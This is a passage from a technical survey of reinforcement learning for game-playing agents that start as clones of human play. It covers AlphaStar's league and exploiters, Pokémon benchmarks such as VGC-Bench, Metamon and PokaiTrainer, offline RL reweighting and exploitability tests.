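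3. Train the learner against opponents drawn with the equilibrium probabilities.
4. Add the result to the pool and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, this method starts from rock, adds paper and then scissors, and finishes with the equilibrium mixture of all three. In a large game, the pool may need far more policies than anyone can train. Filling in the payoff table also takes many games, since a pool of 20 policies has 190 pairs, or 190,000 games at 1,000 games per pair.

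Any rule that uses frozen opponents also reduces the training data from each game, because PPO learns only from moves that the current policy made. In a two-player game against a frozen copy, half the moves are useless for training.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league mixes self-play with play against past versions and adds agents trained only to find weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once and added frozen copies of each to the league as opponents. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players.

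| Agent | Opponents | Saves a frozen copy | Returns to the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents, one per faction | 35% current main agents, 50% past players, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or older versions of them when the exploiter rarely wins | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it saves a copy |
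| 6 league exploiters | Past players of every kind | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With probability 25% each time it saves a copy |

Only the main agents are intended for final use. An exploiter can rely on a trick that any prepared opponent would stop, because it just has to use the trick against the main agent often enough for the main agent to learn a defence.

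When an agent plays past players, the league doesn't draw them uniformly. If the learner beats an opponent with probability $x$, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to a weight $f(x)$. The default weight is $(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about their own strength. With $p=2$ and three past opponents, the shares are as follows:

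| | Learner wins 95% | Learner wins 60% | Learner wins 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weight $(1-x)^2$ | 0.3% | 20% | 80% |
| Weight $x(1-x)$ | 11% | 54% | 36% |

Under a uniform draw, a third of the games go to an opponent the learner almost always beats. A uniform draw also gives little weight to a rare but highly effective counter-strategy when the pool contains hundreds of harmless opponents, whereas the hard weighting makes the learner deal with it.

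The clone also serves as the reset point for exploiters. Without a reset, an exploiter that has just perfected an early attack would probably keep using early attacks. Resetting it to the clone restores the whole range of human strategies. Random weights would not work as a reset point, because a main exploiter has at most 4 billion steps between resets, and in the human-data ablation even 10 billion were too few for a random start.

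Vinyals and colleagues tested different leagues in the same reduced set-up as the human-data ablation. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the paper's formula, the agent from the full league would beat the agent trained without exploiters 67% of the time, but training the exploiters takes additional computing.

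### VGC-Bench

Angliss and colleagues built VGC-Bench, a benchmark for Pokémon's official doubles format. Each Pokémon has 107 possible actions, counting moves, targets, switches and the once-per-battle type change. With two Pokémon in play, a player has up to 11,449 combinations per turn, although many are illegal at any given moment. The only reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The researchers trained six agents with PPO. Three started from random weights and chose opponents by self-play, fictitious play or double oracle. The other three used the same methods but started from a policy cloned from human battles. All six trained for the same number of steps and with the same number of teams. The policy and the critic were separate networks, so the critic's early errors could not disturb the policy through shared layers.

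They repeated the experiment with 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams, using five random seeds for each number of teams. For a given seed, each larger set of teams contained the smaller ones. The comparison also included the clone, three scripted players, and a small language model that read a description of the battle and picked an action. Each pair of agents played 1,000 games, spread evenly over the seeds, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The exception was the language model, which was slow and played only 100 games per opponent.

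Alpha-Rank turned the win rates into a ranking. It models a population that keeps switching to agents that beat its current one, and it ranks each agent by how much time the population spends on it. This suits games with cycles, where an average win rate can hide an opponent that beats an agent every time.

| Agent | 1 team | 4 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, then self-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
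| Clone, then fictitious play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Clone, then double oracle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-play from scratch | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Fictitious play from scratch | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Double oracle from scratch | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Clone alone | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Scripted, several heuristics | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Scripted, strongest move | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Language model | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Random player | 11 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

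The agents that started from the clone took the top three places at every size. In an earlier run with 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams and only 100 games per pairing, Angliss and colleagues had used Elo ratings instead. There too, each of the three rules did better when training started from the clone than from random weights.

The clone alone was a mediocre player. With 1, 4 and 16 teams, it ranked below all three agents trained from scratch, and with 64 teams it ranked below two of them. With 1 and 4 teams, it also ranked below a script that scores each move with a fixed formula. Yet the agents trained from scratch finished behind those that started from the clone. The clone's benefit therefore went beyond its own playing strength, since PPO could reach that level from scratch within the training budget.

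One possible explanation is that starting from the clone saves training time. Suppose all agents improve along the same curve, and a random start needs 40% of the training budget to reach the clone's level. A cloned start would then finish where a random start would be after 140% of the budget. The agents trained from scratch overtook the clone before their budget ran out, so the time saved would be less than one full budget. Alternatively, the clone may lead to better play that a random start would not find even with more time, because it already makes sensible switches and combines its two Pokémon's attacks. Training from random weights for twice as many steps would help to decide between these explanations. If the resulting agents were still weaker than the fine-tuned clones, saved time could not fully explain the clones' advantage.

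The table also gives only ranks, so it doesn't show the size of the gaps. With one team, the clone was at a disadvantage because it had learned from people who played thousands of different teams, whereas the scratch agents had trained only on the team in the test.

That specialisation has a price, which Angliss and colleagues measured by matching the top-ranked agents from the four sizes against one another. The table gives each agent's win rate against the agent that trained with a single team:

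| Teams in training | Playing the single team | Playing 72 unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 60% |
| 16 | 26% | 63% |
| 64 | 30% | 67% |

The specialist beat every opponent by a wide margin on its own team but lost to every opponent on unfamiliar teams, and it lost by more when the opponent's training was more varied. Although the agent started from a clone with broad human experience, fine-tuning on one team left it much worse at playing other teams than agents with more varied training.

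### Comparing the opponent rules

Among the agents that started from the clone, self-play did best with 1, 4 and 64 teams, and double oracle did best with 16. Angliss and colleagues consider self-play the most reliable choice with one team and the differences negligible with more teams. In their earlier run, fictitious play looked the most reliable, so the ordering is probably mostly noise. *PokaiTrainer*, a later doubles agent, also improved its clone by self-play, with search added.

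This is a little surprising, because Pokémon has the cycles that fictitious play and double oracle are supposed to prevent. In the earlier run with one team, the fictitious-play agent trained from scratch beat the cloned fictitious-play agent 83–17. The cloned agent beat the double-oracle agent trained from scratch by the same score, and the double-oracle agent beat the fictitious-play agent trained from scratch 62–38. The cycles became less visible as the number of teams grew. One possible reason is that random teams already force a learner to face varied opponents, even when it plays against its own policy, so a pool of old policies adds less variety.

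AlphaStar's ablations show more clearly what each rule buys. All of these agents began as clones and had the KL anchor, and they differed only in their opponents:

| Opponents | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Half current copy, half past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,540 |
| Current copy only | 1,519 |
| Past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,273 |
| Past versions drawn uniformly | 1,143 |

By the paper's formula, the agent trained against a uniform draw of past versions would lose 73% of its games to the one trained against the half-and-half mixture. Vinyals and colleagues also measured forgetting by taking each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions and averaging it over training. This average was 46% for pure self-play and about 70% for the other three. So self-play learned nearly as fast as the mixture but forgot more, and at any given time some earlier version could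 usually beat it.

Rudolph and colleagues' comparison of seven algorithms, described earlier, favours plain policy gradients over fictitious play and double oracle. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain the result. For each combination of game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten fresh seeds, making 7,000 runs in all. The double-oracle algorithm was largely uncompetitive, while the fictitious-play algorithm sometimes matched PPO but usually did worse. In direct matches, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, PPO beat the fictitious-play algorithm by an average of 0.09 to 0.28 points, depending on the game, and the double-oracle algorithm by 0.28 to 0.49.

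The result bears only indirectly on the Pokémon agents. Rudolph and colleagues tested full algorithms, which solve a new learning problem for each addition to the pool, so they make few additions in 10 million steps. In VGC-Bench, fictitious play and double oracle only change which opponents a continuously training PPO learner meets, which takes much less compute. That may be why double oracle was a poor choice in the small games but a good one in Pokémon. Also, none of the agents in the small games started from a clone.

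*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compares training against current and past opponents in a four-player card game. A PPO agent trained against its current policy won 43.5% of its games against three copies of a good scripted player, where an equal share would be 25%. An agent trained against a mixture of its current policy and up to 20 saved checkpoints won 40.6%. Training against the current policy also gave better results against two weaker scripted players, and it remained better when the researcher replaced PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each move. The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner can already exploit, so part of the training repeats what it has already learned.

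A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is the amount of training data. In current-policy play the learner controls all four seats and trains on every decision, whereas with checkpoints it trains only on the seats it controls. Each run lasted 320,000 games, so the current-policy agent may have learned from up to four times as many decisions. The differences are also small for a single seed and 1,000 test games, since chance alone can easily produce a gap of two points. The paper notes that checkpoints might make the agent more robust in longer training.

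These comparisons favour using much of a limited training budget for games against the current policy. Only the AlphaStar comparison also measured forgetting, which was serious enough under self-play to justify keeping some past opponents.

### Exploiter tests

Angliss and colleagues also tested how agents fare against an opponent trained to beat them, which a ranking among known opponents does not measure. They used an exploiter test of the kind introduced by Timbers and colleagues. For each number of training teams, they froze the top-ranked agent, trained a new agent (the exploiter) against it with PPO, and took the exploiter's highest win rate as the measure of exploitability. Every exploiter played with the single team from the one-team setting, however many teams its target had trained with.

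Exploiters that started from the human clone won about 100% of their games against practically every target. Those that started from random weights did about as well against the agents trained on several teams, but clearly worse against the one-team agent.

If Angliss and colleagues had run only the test from random weights, the one-team agent would have looked fairly robust. An exploiter's win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the target is, so a low score can mean either that the target is solid or that the exploiter failed to learn. Here the exploiter had failed to learn. In their earlier run, where exploiters needed only 3 million steps, they had started from the clone because a random exploiter can struggle to get any reward signal from a strong opponent. This is the sparse-reward problem again, and a clone wins often enough to overcome it.

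The test disadvantages agents trained with many teams. An agent trained with 64 teams had used the test team in only about one battle in 64, while the exploiter trained only on battles with that team. But the exploiter also beat the one-team agent, which did not have this disadvantage. None of the three opponent rules produced an agent that was hard to exploit.

Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, measure how much cloning helps an exploiter. ByteRL is the strongest program for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which each player drafts a deck and then plays with it. It won the game's 2022 competition by a large margin, and a version for the commercial game Hearthstone beat one of China's top ten players. ByteRL learned through a variant of fictitious play, and its developers claim that the latest policy, not just the average policy, converges to an equilibrium.

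Haluška and Schmid cloned ByteRL itself. They recorded 125,000 matches between two copies of it, about 3.5 million decisions, and trained small networks to predict its moves. Leaving out the very common "pass" moves raised the clone's win rate by almost 7 points. A network with two hidden layers did better than one with a single layer, but even larger networks soon overfitted and won less often. The best clone won 42.4% of its games against the original, despite having no memory of earlier turns.

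They then fine-tuned this clone against a frozen ByteRL using PPO, and trained a second set of exploiters from random weights. The critic started from random weights in both cases. In this game each match normally generates a new set of cards for the players to draft from. The researchers limited the number of different sets to make the task easier, and let ByteRL draft the decks for both sides. Each figure in the table is the average win rate over five seeds at the end of training:

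| Card sets | Exploiter from the clone | Exploiter from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90% | 81% |
| 64 | 82% | 78% |
| 128 | 80% | 81% |
| 256 | 80% | 72% |
| 512 | 73% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 54% | 42% |

Runs stopped once the exploiter had averaged more than 75% over its last five checks, so the upper rows understate what longer training could achieve and are weak evidence of the gap between starting points. Training speed is more informative there. With up to 128 card sets, exploiters that started from random weights took more than twice as long to reach 75% as those that started from the clone. The last two rows show the effect of difficulty. With 1,024 sets, the exploiter that started from random weights ended at 42%, roughly where the clone had been before any reinforcement learning.

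A fairly small network can therefore beat ByteRL, at least when it can practise on a limited range of cards. Haluška and Schmid call their results preliminary, and their exploiters never had to draft their own decks. Still, the method needs only records of the target's play and the chance to play against it, so it would work on an opponent whose weights are secret.

### Exploiters that fall behind

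In a league, the exploiters are repeatedly reset to the clone while the main agent keeps improving. After each reset, they have to train from the clone's level up to the main agent's, and that gap grows as training continues.

Han and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league for TStarBot-X with about a thirtieth of the training speed. At that speed, giving exploiters as many steps between resets as AlphaStar's had would have taken more than ten days per cycle. With shorter cycles, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and catching up became harder as training went on. Within a few days the main agent settled on one of two early attacks, and no opponent in the league punished it for that.

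TStarBot-X started some exploiters from the strategy-specific clones described earlier and others from the weights of an older exploiter. Among the old exploiters that won between 20% and 50% of their games against the main agent, it chose the one with the highest win rate. If none fell in that range, the new exploiter started from its original clone. An exploiter of this strength is weak enough for the main agent to learn from and strong enough to keep improving. After 57 days, TStarBot-X beat two players from StarCraft II's Master league 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters, from the league above, 7–0 and 4–1.

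AlphaStar had more computing power, but its main exploiters also became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues saw the same decline in their own copy of the league, but they think the exploiters were losing the ability to find weaknesses that were still there. As evidence, they cite published games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack that uses defensive turrets as weapons.

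Their own program, ROA-Star, keeps AlphaStar's exploiters and adds two kinds that each have a set task. Both follow a human strategy summary $z$ that stays the same until the next reset:

- Exploitative exploiters get a strategy with which the main agent wins often. They restart from the main agent's latest weights, so there is no climb, and spend their time perfecting the details.
- Explorative exploiters get a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. They restart from the clone, which still knows something about unusual strategies that the main agent has dropped.

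The clone is thus the better starting point for finding a forgotten strategy, and the main agent for sharpening a current one.

To measure robustness, they trained several versions for five days each and found each main agent's lowest win rate against any of the others. It was 6% for the plain AlphaStar league. Giving exploiters random strategies raised it to 12%, and choosing the strategies as described above raised it to 21%. The full ROA-Star, which also learns to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and earns rewards for scouting, reached 50%. After ten days, the lowest win rate against all the models from both leagues was 44% for ROA-Star and 1% for the AlphaStar copy. Since the new exploiters account for only part of the five-day gain, the ten-day gap can't be credited to them alone. But a main agent that loses 99% of its games to some opponent has an obvious weakness, which supports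 the view that the old exploiters had stopped finding such weaknesses.

A third approach is to make each exploiter learn faster. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the fact that in a league the target's own critic is available. When an exploiter makes a move, they adjust its reward according to how good the target thinks its new position is:

$$R'=R-\alpha\gamma\max_a Q_{\text{target}}(s',a)$$

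Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the position after the exploiter's move, $Q_{\text{target}}$ is the target's estimate of its own prospects for each reply, and $\alpha$ is a small weight, between 0.005 and 0.1 in their board-game and boxing tests. If the target's estimate is poor, the exploiter gets a reward before the game ends. To stop the exploiter from collecting such rewards forever, they shift the added term so that it is never positive.

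The forecast can be wrong, particularly in positions the target has never seen, so the adjusted reward may favour the wrong moves. This is tolerable for an exploiter because the main agent still learns only from real results. In Connect 4, the adjusted reward made learning much faster than the plain one, even though the target's evaluation looked only three moves ahead. In a boxing video game, the adjusted reward beat a reward for winning alone, but a hand-made reward for each punch landed did better than both.

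### Matches against people

Playing against people is a different way to test whether an agent can be exploited. If the agent has a weakness that people can understand, they need only a handful of games to find it, and they have no trouble getting started against a strong opponent.

By design, AlphaStar's official results do not measure how the program would hold up in repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaStar played on the public ladder under anonymous accounts, so opponents didn't know what they were facing and had no chance to prepare.

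Huang and colleagues had three professional players each play 20 games against ROA-Star and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The program led at first against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10.

Angliss and colleagues asked three people to play five games in a row against their one-team agent, a clone fine-tuned by self-play, and to try to exploit it. The players had unlimited time for each move. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one, who was also one of the paper's authors. It also managed to win against Aaron Traylor, a regional champion who has competed at several World Championships. Angliss and colleagues describe these matches as anecdotal. The testers found the agent strong at first but noticeably weaker in certain positions, and after enough games the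 better players learned to beat it.

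## Fine-tuning with recorded data and with search

PPO self-play improves a clone through new games, usually without further use of the recorded ones. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses the recorded games to learn which moves led to good results, without any new play. With search, a program looks ahead at each decision, guided by the clone, and the network then trains on the search results. Researchers have tried both offline reinforcement learning and search on a large scale in Pokémon.

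### Reweighting the recorded moves

Offline reinforcement learning can keep the cloning loss and simply give each recorded move a weight:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w(h_n,a_n)\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid h_n)$$

Here $h_n$ is everything the player had observed up to that decision. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary cloning. Otherwise the weight comes from a critic $Q(h,a)$, which predicts the result if the player makes move $a$ now and follows the learner's policy afterwards. The critic learns from the records alone. For each recorded move, training pulls its prediction towards the reward that followed plus its own prediction one turn later. The advantage of a move is then

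$$A(h,a)=Q(h,a)-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b\mid h)\,Q(h,b)$$

which is positive if the move did better than the policy would be expected to do from that position. There are two common ways to turn it into a weight:

- The exponential weight is $w=e^{\beta A}$, so better moves count for more and worse ones for less.
- The binary filter sets $w=1$ if $A>0$ and $w=0$ otherwise, so the learner copies only the moves that beat its own average.

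The exponential weight leads back to the KL anchor. Suppose the recorded players choose move $a$ in some position with frequency $\pi_D(a)$. The weighted loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_D(a)\,w(a)$. The sum in the advantage is the same for every move in the position, so it cancels and leaves

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_D(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

This is the policy of a learner with a KL anchor of weight $1/\beta$ to a perfect clone. For the three moves in the earlier example, with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values 0, 0.5 and 1, $\beta=2$ gives the moves probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, the same as an anchor of weight 0.5.

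With the binary filter, a learner that starts as a clone of the same players has an average value of 0.2. Moves 2 and 3 have higher values than that, so the learner drops move 1 and plays move 2 with probability 0.67 and move 3 with probability 0.33. Its average value rises to 0.67, and after that only move 3 passes the filter.

Neither weighting can teach the policy a move that is missing from the recorded data. Some versions therefore add a term that rewards the policy for choosing the move the critic values most, whether or not it was recorded. But the critic has no data on unrecorded moves, so it may overrate them. In self-play, the learner tries the moves it overrates and the results correct its estimates, but offline training provides no such correction.

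### Rebuilding a player's view from spectator logs

Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, used this method to train Metamon, a family of agents for Pokémon singles, in which each player has one Pokémon in play at a time. They chose the four oldest versions of the game. Players there see nothing of the opposing team until it enters the battle, so the logs on Pokémon Showdown leave out far more than the open-team-sheet doubles logs behind the VGC-Bench clone. Their software rebuilds each player's view in four steps:

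1. It replays the log and collects everything the battle reveals about both teams.
2. It fills the gaps by drawing from statistics on how people build their teams.
3. It goes back to the first turn and gives one player full knowledge of their own team, including the guessed parts, but only the public information about the other team.
4. It converts the result to the format that the agent sees in live play.

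In one case, the log showed only the name of a player's Jynx, so the software guessed its item, ability and all four moves. A wrong guess can make a sensible decision look like a blunder. For example, if the software gives a Pokémon an attack it didn't have, the record may show an expert passing up a winning move.

The logs omit some choices. When a Pokémon is asleep, for example, its player still picks a move, but the move has no effect and does not appear in the log. Grigsby and colleagues first filled these gaps with the predictions of a small clone, and later with those of a more accurate one. A clone with 15 million weights trained on the better labels was stronger than one with 200 million weights trained on the old labels. The better labels made no detectable difference to the agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, as you would expect if the weighting had already been filtering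 out the bad labels.

The process yielded 475,000 battles from 2014 onwards, which contain about 950,000 sequences and 38 million decisions. The agents are transformers that choose among nine actions and see only the opponent's active Pokémon, so they have to remember the rest of the opposing team. Most of the reward comes from the 100 points for a win, with small additions for damage, status conditions and knock-outs.

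### From imitation to games between agents

Offline reinforcement learning on the human records alone beat cloning at every network size, and the choice of weighting made little difference. Grigsby and colleagues then had a mixture of their agents play one another, added these games to the human ones, and trained again. They used unusual teams in the new games, hoping that the agent would not mistake a person with an ordinary team on the public ladder for one of its training partners.

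The table adds up each agent's record against people over the four versions of the game. The last column gives an agent's estimated chance of beating a random member of a group of 16 of the project's agents, averaged over the four versions and two collections of teams. These estimates come from the project's code repository, Metamon.

| Agent | Training data (sequences) | Record against people | Rating among agents |
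|---|---|---|---|
| Small clone | 950,000 human | 140–238 (37%) | – |
| Large, offline reinforcement learning | Same | 221–225 (50%) | 37% |
| SyntheticRL-V0 | Added 1 million from games between agents | 209–180 (54%) | 43% |
| SyntheticRL-V1 | Added another 1 million | 348–251 (58%) | 44% |
| V1, fine-tuned on its own games | V1's data and 2 million from self-play | 260–195 (57%) | – |
| V1++, fine-tuned on varied games | V1's data and 2 million with unusual teams | 225–161 (58%) | 46% |
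| SyntheticRL-V2 | V1++'s data and 100,000 new human | 367–236 (61%) | 56% |

The records understate the progress, because Showdown matches stronger players with stronger opponents. Showdown corrects for this with GXE, an estimate of a player's chance of beating a random opponent on the ladder. The large agent trained only on human games had a GXE of 41–58%, depending on the version, while SyntheticRL-V2 reached 64–80% and was in the top 10% of active players. The best human players reach 74–90%.

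The first two rows also differ in network size, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of offline reinforcement learning alone. The last step also reflects more than one change, because SyntheticRL-V2 had a new type of critic that let far fewer recorded moves through the binary filter. This suited a dataset made up mostly of mediocre play. Even so, according to the repository, almost all of the project's improvement came from large, varied sets of games between agents.

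Metamon uses human play differently from AlphaStar and the VGC-Bench agents. SyntheticRL-V0, V1 and V2 each began from random weights, with human games in the training data throughout. Grigsby and colleagues point out that one weighted loss can replace the two stages of cloning and fine-tuning. Human games fell from all of the training data to about a fifth by SyntheticRL-V2.

### When the records fix the opponent

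One row of the table comes from a test of the unusual teams, in which Grigsby and colleagues had SyntheticRL-V1 play recent copies of itself with realistic teams, then trained it further on those games. The retrained agent beat the original V1 in 59% to 64% of games, depending on the version, while a control with the same extra training on the old data won 48% to 54%. Against people, the improvement was inconsistent. After watching the agent's battles, the researchers concluded that it played as if every opponent were SyntheticRL-V1.

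Plain offline learning always has this weakness because the records determine the opponents. The critic learns what happened after each move against those players, so the policy becomes a best response to them. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors records in which both players choose rock 60% of the time and each other move 20%. Offline reinforcement learning on these records learns to always play paper. As in the earlier example of naive self-play, this best response is more exploitable than the clone, with an exploitability of 1 instead of 0.4.

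Training an agent to beat the recorded players is close to the right objective if it will face the same population that produced the records. Grigsby and colleagues explicitly aim for this, and GXE measures it. It is the wrong objective for an agent that has to hold up against opponents who adapt, and a poor one when the recorded players are weak, since the agent learns little from beating them.

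Chen and colleagues' remedy is to simulate new opponents by reweighting the games. If $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded opponent's policy and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the policy of the opponent they want to simulate, a recorded step gets the weight

$$w=\prod_j\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{rec}}(a_j\mid s_j)}$$

where the product runs over the moves $a_j$ that the opponent has made so far in the game, each in information set $s_j$. To simulate an opponent who always plays paper, the method gives recorded rounds against paper a weight of $1/0.2=5$ and all other rounds a weight of 0. The learner then finds scissors. The method averages this reply into the learner's past policies, reweights the records to match the average, and trains again. This is fictitious play without a single new round.

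The method becomes unstable in long games because the ratios multiply. If the simulated opponent is twice as likely as the recorded one to make each of its moves, the weight after 20 moves is about a million, and a few games dominate the training. Chen and colleagues reduce the instability by sampling data in proportion to the weights instead of multiplying the loss by them.

Gaps in the records are a separate problem. In a second example, one player has an extra move identical to rock, but the records contain it only in rounds where the opponent chose scissors. The move therefore seems to win every time, and a naive learner always plays it, although paper would beat it. To handle this, Chen and colleagues use conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers the critic's estimates for moves with little support in the data. Their method reached significantly lower exploitability than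 earlier offline methods in matrix games, poker and board games, and they also tried it in a physical contest between a person and a robot. The weights would vary far more in Pokémon singles battles, which last from about 20 to 100 turns.

*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) describes a related method for games in which two players each make one choice at the same time. The method first fits a payoff function to the records. Both players then start from a reference policy and improve against each other in the fitted game, which includes a KL penalty. If the reference policy is a clone, this is anchored self-play with the fitted payoffs in place of a simulator. The result can only be as good as those payoffs.

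### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results of a NeurIPS 2025 competition that let other teams use Metamon's approach. The organisers released 4 million human demonstrations, 18 million synthetic battles and a set of trained agents. Teams competed in two versions of singles, the first-generation game and the current ninth-generation one. Teams that had built on the organisers' agents took 13 of the 16 places in the final brackets.

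PA-Agent, the winner of the first-generation event, began with offline learning on the human games, then went through six rounds of training on games between its own models. Over those rounds, its developers cut the human share of the data from 100% to 10% to stop low-quality human decisions from interfering. PA-Agent beat the runner-up, which had fine-tuned SyntheticRL-V2 on more than a million self-play games, by 50 games to 28. Neither team reported a run without human data, so the result does not show whether the initial training on human games was needed.

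The organisers also kept improving their own agents. In the ninth-generation game, GXE against people rose from 50% for an agent trained on few synthetic battles to 64% for a successor trained on far more, and then to 71% for Kakuna, a larger network trained on 7 million further battles between agents. Improvement was smaller in the four older games, where Kakuna scored 82%, 70%, 63% and 64%, compared with 77%, 68%, 64% and 66% for SyntheticRL-V2 about a year earlier. Among the project's own agents, Kakuna's average rating was 67%, compared with 56% for SyntheticRL-V2. Much of the gain from extra games between agents may therefore be skill at beating agents, although Kakuna was also a smaller network than SyntheticRL-V2 and had to learn a fifth game.

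Foul Play won the ninth-generation event without having learned from any games. It searches possible continuations of a battle with a fast simulator and scores the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. It guesses the opponent's hidden items and moves from usage statistics and narrows the guesses as the battle goes on. It beat the runner-up 50–14 in the final, but it entered the first-generation bracket as only the eighth seed. Grigsby and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they played SyntheticRL-V2 against it. The two drew in third- and fourth-generation games, and SyntheticRL-V2 won in the first two generations, where battles are longest and a search covers the smallest part of the battle.

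### Solving an equilibrium at every decision

Foul Play's search picks each side's moves separately instead of computing an equilibrium, and this kind of search can settle on play that a prepared opponent exploits. *PokaiTrainer* describes an agent for the official doubles format that solves for an equilibrium at every decision and learns from the solutions. The method adapts *Student of Games* to a game with simultaneous moves and a lot of randomness.

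The agent's network has 5.4 million weights and began as a clone of 122,804 human replays, with 2.56 million decisions. Cloning trained both the policy and a critic, the value network. The main hidden information is which four of their six Pokémon the opponent has brought. There are 15 possibilities before the battle, and at most six once the first two Pokémon are on the field. A decision works as follows:

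1. The policy network shortlists 16 of the opponent's options for the turn, out of roughly 100. It does the same for both players on later turns of the search.
2. For each pair of choices and each possible set of four, a simulator lists the likely outcomes with their probabilities, and the value network scores the resulting positions.
3. The scores form a set of payoff tables, and counterfactual regret minimisation finds an equilibrium for them. It repeatedly shifts probability towards the moves that each player would have done better to choose, and the average over all the repetitions approaches an equilibrium.
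4. The search extends a few continuations by another turn, solves again, and repeats this until its computing budget runs out.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows what a solution looks like. The agent can attack the opponent's left or right Pokémon, and the opponent can protect one of them. The entries are the agent's expected results, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win:

| | Opponent protects left | Opponent protects right |
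|---|---|---|
| Attack left | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Attack right | 0.2 | −0.2 |

At equilibrium the agent attacks left 40% of the time, and its expected result is 0.04 whatever the opponent does. If it always attacked left, an opponent who noticed would reduce its expected result to −0.2.

The solved values then become training targets. If the value network had rated this position at 0.2, training would pull it down towards 0.04. Because the search gets its scores from the same network, though, the network could end up confirming its own errors. For the set of four that the opponent really brought, the target therefore includes the result of the game:

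$$y=(1-c)\,V+c\,z$$

where $V$ is the solved value, $z$ is the result and $c$ sets the mixture. After each batch of self-play the networks train on the new targets, and the next batch begins from the improved networks. The main run repeated this 32 times, with between 1,000 and 3,000 games per round. It took about 250 hours on L40S graphics processors for self-play and 15 on an A100 for training.

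### Results with and without the search

Without search, every policy network from the project lost to a simple program that looks one turn ahead and counts material, which won 71% of the games overall. The program also beat a PPO self-play policy built with the VGC-Bench recipe, but it won only 60.5% of those games, so PPO seems to have produced the better stand-alone policy. With search, even the network from the first round beat the PPO policy 73–27.

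Much of the final strength also came from repeated training. When both sides used the same search, the original clone won only 19.5% of its games against the network from round 32, a gap of about 250 Elo points. After eight more rounds, the network was about as strong as it was at round 32, and early in the game, the value network still overestimated its chances of winning.

The equilibrium solver helped only against an opponent that could exploit the agent. Replacing it with a search like Foul Play's made no clear difference in direct matches, where the replacement won 51.7% of 2,048 games. The developer then tested both against an opponent that sees the agent's move probabilities and the true hidden Pokémon, which won 83.6% of its games against the replacement and 49.6% against the equilibrium solver. Like the earlier exploiter tests, this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because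 the informed opponent does not plan a full best response.

On the public ladder, the agent played 150 best-of-three sets from two new accounts and won 89 (59%). Its opponents had an average rating of about 1,320. One account peaked at 1,492, which briefly put it in the format's top 500, but both accounts kept returning to between 1,350 and 1,400. That range is consistent with the win rate, since a player rated 1,375 should beat one rated 1,320 about 58% of the time. The second account searched for much longer, with a median of 23 seconds per decision instead of 2.7. Longer search had clearly helped against copies of the same agent, but on the ladder the second account won only one more set than the first, 45 compared with 44.

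### What the clone contributed

Every run of PokaiTrainer started from the clone, which the paper lists as a limitation. It is therefore unclear whether the clone improved the final agent, only saved training time, or made no difference.

The clone most likely helped by improving the shortlist, as in the bridge search. A random network that picked 16 of 100 options would include any particular good reply only 16% of the time. On the ladder, the trained network's shortlist contained the opponent's actual pair of moves on 64% of the turns where the developer could check. That figure is for the network after 32 rounds, so part of it came from self-play.

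On the other hand, search can train a network from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero showed in Go. A doubles battle lasts only 5 to 20 turns, so even random play soon produces real results for the value network to learn from. The final network also beat the clone by a wide margin, so most of its strength was not copied. Running the same 32 rounds from random weights would settle much of the question, and would take about 265 GPU-hours, which is little compared with most of the projects described here.

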